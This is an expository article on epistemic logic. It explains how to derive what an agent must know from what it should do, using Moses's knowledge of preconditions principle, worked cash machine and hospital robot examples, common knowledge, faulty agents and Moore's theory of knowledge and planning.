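# Deriving what an agent should know from what it should do, and explaining its actions in logic

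## Knowledge, action and obligation: the ideas needed

Epistemic logic is the branch of logic that deals with knowledge. It gives an exact meaning to sentences such as "the pilot knows that the engine is running", so that people can prove things about who knows what. Since about 1980, researchers in artificial intelligence and distributed computing (the study of programs that run on many connected machines) have used it to work out what an agent must know from what it should do, and to explain the agent's actions by what it knows. An agent here is anything that chooses actions based on the information it has, such as a person, a robot or a ten-line program.

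*Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) gives the example of a bank that wants its cash machines to pay only customers with a large enough balance. Alice has plenty of money, but the machine has lost its connection to the bank and refuses her. It has to refuse even though the bank's rule concerns only her balance, which is large enough. If the machine paid customers without knowing their balance, then sooner or later, with exactly the same signals coming in, it would pay someone whose account was empty. The bank's rule therefore implies that the machine must know a customer's balance is large enough before it pays. This requirement also explains why the machine refused Alice, since it did not know that her credit was good.

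No single theory covers both deriving what an agent should know from what it should do and explaining its actions. The ideas needed come from epistemic logic, distributed computing, planning, deontic logic (the logic of obligation) and research on explainable agents. Researchers in these fields sometimes use the same word in different senses, notably "precondition", so the terms need to be defined first.

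### An illustration: the hospital robot

An invented example illustrates the definitions. A robot has to bring medicine to a hospital patient, and three yes/no facts describe its world: the patient is allergic to penicillin, the penicillin is in the left cabinet (otherwise it is in the right one), and the corridor light is on. All eight combinations of these facts are equally likely. If the patient is allergic, the robot must fetch a substitute from the fridge. Otherwise, it must take penicillin from whichever cabinet holds it.

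| State | Allergic | Penicillin in left cabinet | Corridor light on | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | yes | yes | yes | fetch substitute |
| s2 | yes | yes | no | fetch substitute |
| s3 | yes | no | yes | fetch substitute |
| s4 | yes | no | no | fetch substitute |
| s5 | no | yes | yes | take from left |
| s6 | no | yes | no | take from left |
| s7 | no | no | yes | take from right |
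| s8 | no | no | no | take from right |

The robot has two *sensing actions*, actions whose purpose is to change what it knows. It can read the patient's chart and look in the left cabinet. For now, we assume that the chart is always right and the robot always sees correctly. Without sensing, the robot could do no better than go straight to the fridge every time, which is correct in four of the eight states.

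### States, evidence and knowledge

A *state*, written s, is one complete way the world could be, as far as the model describes it. The robot's model has the eight states in the table. None of them includes the colour of the cabinets, because the model leaves it out.

The agent's *local state*, ℓ, is the information it has available when it chooses an action. For the robot, this is whatever it has read and seen so far. The modeller decides what the local state records, and *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) compares two options. If the local state holds the agent's complete history, the agent never forgets that it once knew something. If it holds only the present contents of memory, two different pasts can lead to the same contents, and the agent can lose knowledge. For example, a robot that cleared its memory whenever it recharged would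 lose what it had read in the chart and have to read it again.

The *evidence set*, E(ℓ), contains the states compatible with the local state ℓ. Before the robot senses anything, the set contains all eight states. If the robot reads "allergic" on the chart, the set contains s1 to s4. If the robot instead looks in the left cabinet and finds no penicillin, the set contains s3, s4, s7 and s8.

An agent *knows that* p, written K p, when p holds in every state of its evidence set. After finding the left cabinet empty, the robot knows that the penicillin is in the right cabinet, although it has never looked there. Before reading the chart, it does not know that the patient is allergic, even if this is true, because its evidence set still contains states in which the patient is not allergic.

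What an agent knows thus depends on which states the model contains as well as on what happens. In Moses's example, Alice sends Bob a message at time 1, and it reaches him at time 2. If messages sometimes get lost, Alice does not know at time 2 that Bob has it. If every message arrives in exactly one step, she does know, although the events are the same in both cases. Similarly, an engineer who forgot that the hospital sometimes keeps penicillin in a third place would credit the robot with knowledge it lacks.

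Two properties of K matter later. The first is that an agent can know only what is true, so K p implies p, as long as the actual state always belongs to the evidence set. Halpern and Moses call this the knowledge axiom and note that it is the main property philosophers use to distinguish knowledge from belief. The second is introspection, which means that an agent always knows whether it knows p. This seems reasonable for a robot with an unread chart, but much less so for a tired person in a cockpit.

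Often the useful notion is a slightly different one. An agent *knows whether* p, in symbols Kw p, when it knows that p is true or knows that p is false:

Kw p = K p ∨ K ¬p

An agent knows whether p is true if it knows p or knows ¬p, written Kp ∨ K¬p (K means "the agent knows that", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not"). A doctor can insist that the robot know whether the patient is allergic without knowing the answer herself. *Beyond knowing that* (2016), a survey of logics of this kind, notes that giving "knows whether" its own symbol makes formulas shorter, simple as the equivalence looks, especially when one agent knows whether another knows whether something is so.

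Kw can also mislead because, unlike K, it does not carry over from a sentence to that sentence's consequences, a point *Knowing Whether* (2013) states precisely. Suppose the robot has found the left cabinet empty but has not read the chart. It knows whether "the patient is allergic and the penicillin is on the left" holds, because it knows the second half is false. That sentence implies "the patient is allergic", but the robot does not know whether the patient is allergic.

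Unlike knowledge, *belief*, written B p, can be false. Ahrenbach (2018), in *Reasoning About Safety-Critical Information Flow Between Pilot and Computer*, uses both K and B in a logic for analysing aviation accidents. An agent believes p when p holds in every state it takes seriously, and these may not include the actual state. Suppose the robot relies on yesterday's stock list, which puts the penicillin on the left, but a nurse moved it this morning. The robot then falsely believes that the penicillin is on the left. In Ahrenbach's logic, an agent's beliefs must still be consistent with one another, and the agent believes everything it knows. Ahrenbach keeps the knowledge axiom but drops introspection about knowledge, arguing that the usual logics assume too much of real people.

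### Conditions on an action

A fact p is a *necessary condition* for an action a if p holds whenever an agent that meets its specification performs a. In symbols, does(a) → p holds in every state that can arise. For a correctly working robot, "the penicillin is in the left cabinet" and "the patient is not allergic" are both necessary conditions for taking penicillin from the left cabinet.

The two facts are necessary for quite different reasons, though. Nobody can take penicillin out of a cabinet that has none. Taking it for an allergic patient, on the other hand, is perfectly possible and may do great harm. Ahrenbach separates the two with a pair of functions. For each action, pre(a) gives the conditions under which the action can happen at all, and the stricter pre_s(a) gives the conditions under which it is safely permissible. A *safety precondition* is a fact that pre_s(a) demands and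 pre(a) does not. In the robot's case:

pre(take from left) = left

pre_s(take from left) = left ∧ ¬allergic

The symbol ∧ means "and". The distinction between a necessary condition and a safety precondition matters when something goes wrong. If a faulty robot takes penicillin for an allergic patient, "not allergic" is no longer a necessary condition of what this robot does. It remains a safety precondition, so we can still say that the robot should not have taken the penicillin.

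A *knowledge requirement* is what an agent must know to perform an action or a plan correctly. Moses proved, for a wide class of systems, that if a fact is a necessary condition for an action, then knowing that fact is also a necessary condition for it. This theorem connects the conditions above to knowledge requirements.

### Knowledge that an observer ascribes, and knowledge that a system represents

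Under the definition of K, an observer determines what an agent knows by listing the possible states and checking what is true in all those in which the agent has a given local state. The agent's internal workings don't matter. Moses gives the extreme example of a bedside lamp's switch. In the OFF position, the switch knows that the lamp is dark. In the ON position, it doesn't know that the lamp is shining if the model contains a state with a burnt-out bulb, but otherwise it does.

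That sounds silly, and many people's first reaction is that the word "knows" has lost its meaning. The defence is that the notion is for the designer to use. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, acknowledge that a process cannot answer questions from this kind of knowledge, and say that the notion is meant for the person reasoning about the system. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, had already argued that it is sometimes correct to ascribe beliefs and wants to a machine, if people do so conservatively, and sometimes necessary in order to express what they know about its state.

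The cash machine can have one of the two kinds of knowledge without the other. Suppose its line to the bank is working and the approval signal arrives only when the account holds enough money. Then credit is good in every state compatible with that signal, so a machine that has received it knows that credit is good. Its program may still consist of a single test for the signal. It need not store a sentence about Alice's credit or have a procedure for working out what follows from one.

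Represented knowledge depends on what the system contains. *The Need for a Meta-Architecture for Robot Autonomy* (2022) quotes a hypothesis by Smith that has long guided work on this kind of knowledge. According to Smith, any intelligent machine will have parts that outside observers naturally read as statements of what it knows, and those same parts will help to cause the behaviour that shows the knowledge. Both conditions are needed, so a printed manual taped to the robot's side does not count, because observers can read it but it does not help to cause the robot's behaviour.

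Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, analysed knowledge as a relation between the state of a machine and the state of its environment over time. He thought it too narrow to define a machine's knowledge as the facts it has encoded as sentences or can derive from those sentences. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties*, pointed out that knowledge in the relational sense obeys the standard laws, including introspection, without the machine having to store any formulas.

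Halpern and Moses hold that the right notion of knowledge depends on the application. Ascribed knowledge is better for deriving requirements, because the result then applies to every design. A cash machine made of relays and one with a large database of logical sentences both have to know that credit is good before they pay. Representation matters when the agent itself has to use the answer, for example when the robot must test whether it knows where the penicillin is before it sets off, or must tell a nurse why it went to the fridge.

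Storing a sentence doesn't prove knowledge either. If a clerk has typed "not allergic" into the wrong patient's chart, the robot may store the sentence and act on it without knowing it. Proving that the stored sentence amounts to knowledge requires showing that it enters memory only when it is true, which is again a claim about how the machine's memory relates to the world.

### Perfect reasoners

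If p holds in every state of the evidence set, so does everything that follows logically from p. Under the standard definition, an agent that knows p therefore knows all of p's consequences, as well as every logical truth. This well-known problem is called *logical omniscience*. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) traces it to Hintikka's 1962 book and notes that these models assume agents are perfect reasoners.

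This is harmless with eight states, but it can cause problems elsewhere. In *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, Halpern and Pucella mention an attacker who cannot factor a large number. The factors follow from the number, so by the definition anybody who knows the number knows its factors, and much of computer security would make no sense. The usual model also ascribes far more knowledge to a human operator than anyone can expect the operator to have, according to *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (2013).

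Halpern and Pucella review four repairs. In the awareness approach, an agent knows p only if p holds throughout its evidence set and the agent is also aware of the sentence p. In algorithmic knowledge, the agent has a procedure that answers "yes", "no" or "?" to a given sentence, and it knows just the sentences that get a "yes". The procedure is sound if it answers "yes" only when the agent knows the sentence under the standard definition, and "no" only when it does not. The syntactic approach lists what the agent knows, and the impossible-worlds approach allows worlds in which the laws of logic may fail. Which approach to use depends on the task.

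The standard definition is adequate for present purposes because, provided the real agent reasons soundly, the only error it can make is to credit the agent with too much knowledge. If even a perfect reasoner with the robot's information would not know which cabinet to open, the robot does not know either, and it needs more information, not cleverer software. But when the definition implies that an operator knew something, it shows only that the fact followed from the operator's information. The operator may not have drawn that conclusion, and an inquiry after an accident may depend on whether they did.

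### Where the "should" comes from

"What the agent should do" covers three rather different things.

It may come from a specification, as with the cash machine. Another of Moses's examples is a computer on a network that must print the largest number held by any machine on the network, and nothing else. If it can print 100 when another machine holds 150, it does not solve the problem. The link from action to knowledge is tightest here, since an agent that breaks the rule is by definition incorrect.

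A plan for reaching a goal gives a looser "should", because someone who lacks the knowledge it requires breaks no rule and only fails to reach the goal. Moore (1980) uses the example of a locked safe in *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action*, the starting point for a theory of how plans depend on knowledge. To open the safe, a person needs to know the combination, or at least to have it on a piece of paper and know to read it first. It would be misleading to conclude that anyone can open the safe because anyone with working hands is physically able to dial the right combination.

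Agents can break norms, and a norm remains in force when it is broken. Moses applies his principle to a legal system that imprisons people only for crimes they committed, and concludes that the judge must know that the accused is guilty. The inference is valid, but it assumes that the system never imprisons an innocent person. Real courts sometimes do, so guilt is not in practice a necessary condition of imprisonment, though it ought to be. The norm therefore supports an obligation, a *duty to know*, which a judge may fail to meet.

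The robot's instructions can be read in each of these ways. Its designers have a specification, the ward has the goal of getting medicine to the patient, and everyone involved has a duty not to give penicillin to anyone it could kill.

The work goes in the same order in each case. An engineer first uses the action that the robot should take in each state to derive what it must know before acting. A plan to meet this requirement then sets when the robot reads the chart and when it looks in the cabinet. The engineer writes the requirement into the robot's program as a test on what it knows, and checks that the test still works when the chart may be wrong or a delivery has gone to the wrong patient. The last step is to turn the derivation into an explanation, so that a nurse who asks why the robot went to the fridge gets an answer she can use.

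## Deriving what a single action requires the agent to know

A specification usually limits an agent's actions by facts about the world and doesn't mention the agent's information. Moses called his theorem linking necessary conditions to knowledge the *knowledge of preconditions principle*. It turns such rules into rules about what the agent must know. For an action a and a fact p, the theorem is:

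If does(a) → p holds in every state that can arise, then does(a) → K p also holds in every state that can arise.

### The proof

The proof's one assumption about the action is that it is *conscious*, which Moses defines to mean that the agent's local state completely determines whether the agent performs it. In this technical sense, which does not require awareness, a thermostat's switching on is a conscious action if the temperature reading determines whether it switches on.

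Suppose that p is a necessary condition for a conscious action a, but that the agent once performs a without knowing p.

1. Call the state in which this happens s, and the agent's local state there ℓ.
2. The agent does not know p, so by the definition of K its evidence set E(ℓ) contains a state s′ in which p is false.
3. The agent has the local state ℓ in s′ too. Since ℓ determines whether it performs a, it also performs a in s′.
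4. In s′, then, the agent performs a although p is false. This contradicts the assumption that p is a necessary condition for a.

In the cash machine example, Alice's account holds plenty of money in state s and is empty in state s′.

Only step 3 uses the assumption, and without it the principle can fail. Suppose a loose wire makes a robot's gripper close at random moments, and nothing in the robot's local state records whether the wire is touching. "The wire is touching" is then a necessary condition for the gripper to close, but the robot does not know it. The principle holds for every fact p only if the action is conscious. One such p is the fact that the agent is performing a, which is trivially a necessary condition for a. By the principle, the agent must then know that it is performing a, which means that it performs a in every state of its evidence set.

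The proof doesn't require the agent's evidence to be reliable. *Unbelievably Complex* (van Ditmarsch, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) derives the principle as a rule in a logic of belief, in which an agent may fail to consider the actual state possible. By an axiom of this logic, an agent believes any fact about its own local state exactly when that fact is true. Whether it performs a is such a fact. An agent that performs a therefore believes that it does, and since performing a implies p, it also believes p.

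The principle also applies to living things. One of Moses's examples is a jellyfish that never stings itself. The cell that fires the sting must know that it is not touching the jellyfish's own body, so biologists can look for the mechanism that gives it this information.

### Printing the maximum

Moses's example of printing the largest number on a network shows how the principle corrects a natural guess about what an agent needs. Four computers stand in a row. Computer 1, which has to print the maximum, holds 75 and receives the message "my number is 100" from computer 2. The maximum is in fact 100.

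Computer 1 must know this before it prints 100, and it does not know this if it could have received the same message while computer 3 held 150.

Computer 1 can print 100 without collecting all the numbers. Suppose the computers pass numbers along the row from the far end, each sending on the larger of its own number and the one it has received. The number computer 2 sends is then the largest held by computers 2, 3 and 4, so computer 1 needs only that number and its own. One message is also enough if no computer can hold a number above 100.

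Even after collecting all the numbers, computer 1 may need evidence that the row contains no other computers. If it considers a fifth computer possible, it can have received all four numbers and still not know that 100 is the maximum.

Computer 1 can even learn the maximum from not receiving a message. Suppose all the computers start at time 0, each message takes one time step, and a computer passes on only numbers larger than any it has sent before. If computer 1 knows that no computer is more than three steps away, it knows at time 3 that 100 is the maximum, because a larger number would have reached it by then.

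In every correct solution, whatever the network, computer 1 thus prints c only when it knows that the maximum is c. In this problem, that knowledge is also sufficient for printing c. The designer has to ensure that computer 1 gets this knowledge and that it detects when it has it.

The requirement doesn't specify how the agent gets the information, so a designer can look for a low-cost way. *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (Nataf, Goren and Moses, 2022) considers a source that holds either 0 or 1 and a recipient that may set a variable to 1 only if the source holds 1. By the principle, the recipient must know that the source holds 1 when it sets the variable. The source can reach the recipient through three relays, and up to two of the machines may crash. In the paper's example, an ordinary chain of messages costs 1001 units, mostly because the lines to the recipient are expensive.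 The paper instead has each relay send the recipient nothing if what it has received from the source is consistent with the value 1, and send a message otherwise.

The recipient can learn little from a single silent relay, since it may have crashed. But if the source held 0, at least one of the three relays would still be running and would send something. So when all three are silent, the recipient knows that the value is 1. This costs 2 units if nothing has crashed, but other runs can cost up to 3003.

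### Comparing the evidence with the permitted actions

The principle starts from one action and gives a condition for performing it. An engineer usually has several actions to choose from and wants to know whether the agent has enough information to choose any of them. For this purpose, let ok(a) be the set of states in which the specification permits action a. The agent can act correctly exactly when

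E(ℓ) ⊆ ok(a) for some action a,

where ⊆ means "lies entirely inside". If the evidence set lies inside ok(a), then a is correct whichever of the compatible states is the actual one. If it lies inside no such set, then for every action the agent might choose, some compatible state makes that action wrong.

The same action must be correct in every compatible state, which is a stronger requirement than each state having some correct action. *I Would If I Could* (2026) gives the example of a robot that has to get to Bob's room but does not know which of two places it is in. It should go right from one and left from the other. Bob's room can be reached from both places, but the robot cannot be sure of going the right way until it learns where it is.

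By this test, what the cash machine must know depends on the exact wording of the bank's rule. The rule permits payment only when credit is good, but it permits refusal in every state. A machine that refuses everyone therefore meets the rule and needs to know nothing. Only a machine that pays needs to know that credit is good. Suppose the bank adds that the machine must never refuse a customer with good credit. Now ok(refuse) contains only the states in which credit is bad, and the machine must *know whether* credit is good every time a customer asks for money. If the line is down, it has no correct action left, so the bank has to relax one of its rules or build a line that never fails.

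For the hospital robot, the table of states gives three sets:

ok(fetch substitute) = {s1, s2, s3, s4}

ok(take from left) = {s5, s6}

ok(take from right) = {s7, s8}

The engineer can now go through everything the robot might have found out.

| What the robot has found out | Evidence set | Action that is correct throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | s1 to s8 | none |
| The patient is allergic | s1 to s4 | fetch substitute |
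| The patient is not allergic | s5 to s8 | none |
| The left cabinet holds the penicillin | s1, s2, s5, s6 | none |
| The patient is not allergic and the left cabinet holds the penicillin | s5, s6 | take from left |
| The patient is not allergic and the left cabinet is empty | s7, s8 | take from right |

The robot must always know whether the patient is allergic. It needs to know where the penicillin is only if the patient is not allergic. It never needs to know whether the corridor light is on, because each of the three sets contains the same states with the light on as with the light off.

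We can also measure the saving. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. Identifying one of eight equally likely states takes 3 bits. Finding out which of the three sets the state belongs to takes 1 bit when the substitute is correct, which happens half the time, and 2 bits for each of the two cabinets, which are correct a quarter of the time each:

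½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits on average.

Walsh (2026), in *Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression*, proves the general result behind this grouping and describes it as a version of a familiar idea in decision theory. If each state has one best action, with a fixed rule to break ties, the coarsest grouping that never changes the agent's choice puts two states together exactly when they have the same best action. Grouping states with different best actions would make the agent choose wrongly in at least one of them, and separating states with the same best action would keep a distinction that the agent never uses.

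The result also gives a way to check whether a summary of the evidence leaves out too much. In Walsh's example, a system is 90% confident in the same conclusion in two cases, but its source is sound in the first and fragile in the second. Acting has a value of 0.50 in the first case and −0.10 in the second, while checking first has a value of 0.35 in both. The system should act in the first case and check in the second, so the 90% figure, even if accurate, is not enough to decide between acting and checking.

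Changing the available actions can change or remove the requirement. If the substitute suited every patient and it were acceptable to give it to everyone, ok(fetch substitute) would contain all eight states, so the robot could fetch it without reading the chart or opening a cabinet. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) describes default actions like this, whose results are guaranteed in every state compatible with the observation but fall short of the best the agent could achieve with more information. A hospital that finds allergy testing slow or unreliable might therefore do better to stock a medicine that everyone can take than to improve the robot's sensors.

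### More than one least requirement

In the robot's table, each state has only one correct action, so there is only one coarsest grouping of the states that works. When some states have more than one correct action, there can be several such groupings.

Suppose a ward stocks two painkillers, A and B. In state 1 the patient tolerates only A, in state 2 the patient tolerates both, and in state 3 the patient tolerates only B. The robot must give a painkiller that the patient tolerates, so

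ok(give A) = {1, 2} and ok(give B) = {2, 3}.

A test for intolerance to A separates state 3 from states 1 and 2, so the robot can then give B in state 3 and A otherwise. A test for intolerance to B separates state 1 from states 2 and 3 and works equally well. The robot needs one of these tests, because without any test its evidence set is {1, 2, 3}, which lies inside neither the set of states where it can give A nor the set where it can give B. Neither test gives all the information that the other does, so there are two different answers to what the robot must know at a minimum.

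What every adequate design has in common is a requirement with an "or" in it:

K(the patient tolerates A) ∨ K(the patient tolerates B)

This requirement is unique, but either test meets it, so the engineer can choose the cheaper or the more reliable one. Walsh's result gives a single answer only because the tie-breaking rule decides in advance which painkiller the robot gives in state 2. The robot does not need to know which of the three states is the actual one.

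A sensor for this task can give different readings in the same state. It could report "A is fine" in state 1, "B is fine" in state 3, and sometimes one and sometimes the other in state 2. *Abstractions for computing all robotic sensors* (2020) allows for such sensors by letting the sets of states for different readings overlap.

Roboticists overlooked some of these alternatives for years. In the 1990s Michael Erdmann proposed designing a sensor by marking, for each action, the states in which the action brings the robot closer to its goal. These regions correspond to ok(a), and the sensor only has to report an action whose region contains the robot's current state. Bruce Donald, another roboticist, described the method as giving exactly the information the task requires. McFassel and Shell (2020), in *Every Action-Based Sensor*, showed that several sensors can be equally minimal and that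 Erdmann's method finds only some of them, because it works backwards from the goal and so considers only the fastest plan.

In their example, a robot moves between seven regions and can sense only the brightness around it and whether a certain landmark is in view. Two regions look the same to it. The fastest plan requires different actions in these two regions, so the robot cannot follow it. A less direct, Z-shaped route requires the same action in both, so the robot can follow it. *A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains* (2023) reaches a similar result for a robot's internal states. A minimal design exists in a very general setting, but it is unique only under further conditions.

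### Agents that act together

When agents must coordinate, one agent's action can be a necessary condition for another's. The principle then applies to what the agents know about each other.

Suppose two robots lift a stretcher from opposite ends. They must lift at the same moment, and only if the patient is strapped in. By the principle, each robot must know that the patient is strapped in. Neither robot lifts unless the other does, so whatever is necessary for robot 2 to lift, including its knowledge about the straps, is also necessary for robot 1 to lift. By the same principle, robot 1 must know that robot 2 knows that the patient is strapped in. The same argument applies to this longer fact and to each longer one that results.

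A fact p is *common knowledge* in a group if everyone knows p, everyone knows that everyone knows p, and so on without end. Moses proves that when a set of conscious actions can occur only simultaneously, every necessary condition for one of them must be common knowledge before any agent acts. He applies this to the *firing squad* problem, in which any member of a group may receive a "go" message, and all members must then fire at the same moment. Nobody may fire unless a "go" has arrived, so its arrival must be common knowledge before anyone fires. A fact becomes common knowledge for all members at once, so if they all fire as soon as the arrival is common knowledge, they fire together.

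How easy this is depends on how the members communicate. If they share a clock and every message takes exactly one time step, a member who receives "go" at time 4 can tell everyone else immediately, and at time 5 its arrival is common knowledge. If messages can get lost, the member who received "go" does not know whether the others have heard. They can send a confirmation, but then they do not know whether it arrived, and each further confirmation leaves its sender with the same uncertainty. The group cannot solve the problem in such a system, and one can derive this before writing a program.

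Actions that must occur in a fixed order need less. Suppose a pharmacist approves a medicine, then a nurse releases it, then the robot delivers it, and nobody acts before the previous person has acted. The pharmacist approves only if a prescription is on file. When the robot delivers the medicine, it must know that the nurse knows that the pharmacist knows that the prescription is on file:

K_robot K_nurse K_pharmacist (prescription on file)

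This is *nested knowledge*, with one level for each agent in the sequence. Moses's proof assumes that the actions are conscious, that each agent remembers having acted, and that the fact, once true, stays true.

Moses cites a result by Chandy and Misra that shows why the order of the levels matters in systems where messages may take any length of time. If the prescription was not on file at first, the robot can gain this nested knowledge only through a chain of messages that passes through the pharmacist, the nurse and the robot in that order. A copy of the prescription sent straight to the robot would tell it that the prescription exists, but not that the nurse knows.

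The principle can also guide the design of a new protocol. In the consensus problem, machines that may crash each start with 0 or 1 and must agree on one of these values. Moses reports that he, Castañeda and Gonczarowski applied the principle twice to this problem. The first application gave, roughly, the rule that a machine decides on 0 when it knows that some machine started with 0. With this rule fixed, the second gave the condition for deciding on 1, which is that the machine knows that no machine knows of a 0. Any protocol that decides earlier than theirs in some cases decides later in others.

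### Where the principle does not apply as it stands

Knowing that a necessary condition holds doesn't always make an action correct. A cash machine that knows a customer's credit is good should still not pay out if the customer only wanted to see the balance. Similarly, in the sequence of pharmacist, nurse and robot, the nurse may know that the pharmacist has checked the prescription but wait ten minutes before releasing the medicine. During that time the robot may have all the nested knowledge that the theorem requires, but it would be wrong to deliver. The knowledge is sufficient only if everyone acts as soon as they have it. The ok(a) test avoids such gaps if the engineer includes every condition for a correct action in ok(a). Any condition the engineer forgets will also be missing from the knowledge requirement.

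The principle also assumes that the agent obeys the rule in every state that can arise. A cash machine that sometimes pays overdrawn customers violates this assumption, as do courts that sometimes imprison innocent people. Even when such a machine pays a customer whose credit is good, one cannot infer that it knew this, because the payment may have been correct by chance. The derivation still establishes what any correct machine has to know, but to conclude that a particular machine has this knowledge, one must first show that the machine is correct.

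Random choices break the link between local state and action. If a robot tosses a coin to decide between two corridors, it can act differently in two states even though its local state is the same in both. The simplest fix is to count the result of the toss as part of the local state at the moment of acting, and the proof then works again. A similar problem arises in asynchronous systems, where agents have no common clock and each must wait for its turn to act. Of two agents with the same local state, one may get its turn while the other does not. Moses notes that variants of the theorems exist for asynchronous systems and for programs that leave some choices open. Where the specification allows occasional errors, a probabilistic version requires only that the agent be sure enough.

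### Faulty agents

Nataf and colleagues use the principle unchanged for machines that merely crash, and so do less than their programs require. *Byzantine* agents are harder to handle because they may depart from their programs in any way, including by sending false messages, and may have records of events that never happened.

*Communication Modalities* (Kuznets, 2024) explains why requiring knowledge is too strong when an agent may be faulty. Suppose a robot must open a fire door only after the smoke alarm has sounded, and its memory may be faulty. Whatever its memory contains, its evidence set includes a state in which the entire record is fake and no alarm has sounded. The robot cannot rule out this state, just as a brain in a vat cannot rule out that its experiences are fake. It therefore never knows that the alarm has sounded, even if the whole system is working perfectly, so under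 the original principle it could never open the door.

The repair, which goes back to earlier work by Moses, is to require something weaker:

K(correct → p)

Here "correct" means that the agent itself is working correctly. The robot may open the door when it knows that, if it is working correctly, the alarm has sounded. A correct robot that follows this rule opens the door only after a real alarm. A faulty robot might open it at any time, but no rule in its program could prevent that.

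Researchers in this field call the weaker condition belief, but unlike Ahrenbach's notion of belief, it need not be consistent. Kuznets, Prosperi and colleagues (2019), in *Causality and Epistemic Reasoning in Byzantine Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that an agent can sometimes detect its own fault by comparing its recorded actions with its program. Once it knows that it is faulty, "if I am correct, then p" is true for every p, so the condition no longer restricts what it does. A robot that can discover its own faults therefore needs a separate rule for what to do when it finds one.

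Messages from other agents need a further change, because the sender may be faulty too. If agent j sends the message p, the recipient can conclude only that *if* j is correct, then j believes p in the weaker sense. Kuznets and his co-workers call this *hope* and write it H:

H_j p = correct_j → K_j(correct_j → p)

A single message of this kind proves nothing about p. But if at most f agents are faulty and f + 1 different agents send the same message, at least one of the senders must be correct. That agent believes p, and what a correct agent believes in this sense is true, so p is true. For example, if at most one of the ward's smoke detectors can be faulty, the robot can rely on an alarm that two of them report.

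This count assumes that the messages come directly from the agents. When agents pass on what they have heard, one faulty relay can corrupt every message that goes through it. Kuznets and colleagues prove that an agent can gain hope that an event occurred only through a chain of messages in which every sender is still correct when it sends. *Network Abstractions for Characterizing Communication Requirements in Asynchronous Distributed Systems* (2023) cites a result by Schlögl and Schmid that f + 1 such chains are enough for belief if they share no agents. Two smoke detectors that report through the same control box are therefore not enough for the robot, because a fault in the box could produce both reports.

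## Deriving what a whole plan requires, and planning to find it out

The knowledge an agent needs to carry out a plan is not just the sum of what each action requires. In the example of the locked safe, a person who has the combination written on a piece of paper doesn't need to know it at the start, because they can read it when they need it. But they must know from the start that the number on the paper is the safe's combination. Neither reading the paper nor turning the dial requires this knowledge, but without it the person cannot know that the plan will work.

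### Knowing which action a description picks out

When Moore worked on this problem, many planning programs described actions in the style of STRIPS, a planner from 1971. For each action, the engineer listed the facts that must hold beforehand (the preconditions), those the action makes true and those that may stop being true. The engineer could add "the agent knows the combination" to the preconditions of dialling a combination, and "the agent knows the telephone number" to those of calling someone.

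Moore objected that such lists miss what these cases have in common. In each case, the agent has a description of an action and must know which action fits it, so one principle covers them all. Nobody can follow the instruction "dial the combination of the safe" until they can turn it into something like "dial 11 left, 22 right, 33 left". Someone who knows how to dial combinations in general knows which action "dial C on safe S" is, provided they know which combination C is and which safe S is.

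The same principle applies to actions that don't seem to need special knowledge. A robot that can move any block anywhere still can't move "my favourite block" back to "its original position" unless it knows which block and position are meant. Often the requirement follows from the definition of the action. If putting block B on block C means moving the hand to B's location, grasping B, moving to the top of C and letting go, then the agent has to know where both blocks are, and the engineer doesn't need to add a separate rule for this.

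An agent also needs to know that its action will work. McCarthy and Hayes proposed in 1969, roughly, that a person can open the safe if they can feasibly dial what is in fact the combination. Moore objected that by this test anyone who can work a dial can open the safe. By his own definition, an agent *can* achieve a goal by a simple action only if it knows which action to perform and knows that performing it will achieve the goal.

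He then extended the definition to longer plans:

- For "do a, then b", the agent must be able, by doing a, to bring about a situation in which it can achieve the goal by doing b.
- For "if p, do a, otherwise do b", the agent must know that p is true and be able to achieve the goal by a, or know that p is false and be able to achieve it by b.
- For "while p, do a", the agent treats the loop as "if p, do a and start the loop again, otherwise stop". When it stops, it must know that it has achieved the goal.

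By the first rule, an agent starting a plan needs to know only what to do first and that it will know what to do next at each later step.

This account covers actions that one person can tell another how to perform. Someone may know all about piano notation and fingering but be unable to play because they have never practised. Moore treats such skills as physical preconditions, like having a free hand. Likewise, an engineer whose robot keeps dropping bottles should not look for a missing fact.

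### How a step supplies knowledge

An agent usually learns more from a sensing action than it directly observes. Moore's example is litmus paper, which turns red in acid and blue in an alkaline solution. To learn from it whether a solution is acid, a person must see the colour, know that the paper has been in the solution, and know how the colour depends on acidity. Somebody who walks in and sees red paper on the table learns only that the paper is red. If the engineer lists "the agent knows whether the solution is acid" as an effect of using litmus paper, the description leaves out the observation and prior knowledge that this conclusion depends on.

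Moore instead derives what the agent knows after an action from a general rule about what it considers possible. The rule replaces each state in the old evidence set with the state the action would have turned it into. If the action was a sensing action, the rule then removes the resulting states that disagree with what the agent observed. The states that remain form the new evidence set, which determines both what the agent has learned and what it still doesn't know.

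For a sensing action that leaves the world unchanged, we can also apply the rule backwards. If the agent observes that q is true, the new evidence set contains exactly those old states in which q holds. So

the agent knows p after observing q exactly when it knew q → p before.

When the hospital robot finds the left cabinet empty, it can therefore conclude that the penicillin is in the right one only if it already knew that the penicillin was in one of the two.

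Ordinary actions can serve as tests too. In another of Moore's examples, John dials a number on the safe and then knows whether it is the combination. The robot could find the penicillin by trying to take it from the left cabinet. It could also find out whether the patient is allergic by giving the penicillin and watching what happens, but this could harm the patient, so a step that supplies knowledge has to meet its own safety preconditions.

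### Recipes, parameters and steps that others perform

Moore was usually willing to assume that everyone knows general procedures such as dialling. Morgenstern's *Knowledge Preconditions for Actions and Plans* (1987) counted the procedure among the things an agent has to know. Lochbaum's *The Use of Knowledge Preconditions in Language Processing* restates Morgenstern's observations in terms of recipes and parameters. A *recipe* is a set of component acts, with constraints on them, that make up a more complex act. The *parameters* are the particular things the act involves. An agent needs a recipe for every act except the primitive ones, which it can perform at will. It must also be able to identify the parameters. What it needs to know for a complex act derives from what it needs to know for the component acts.

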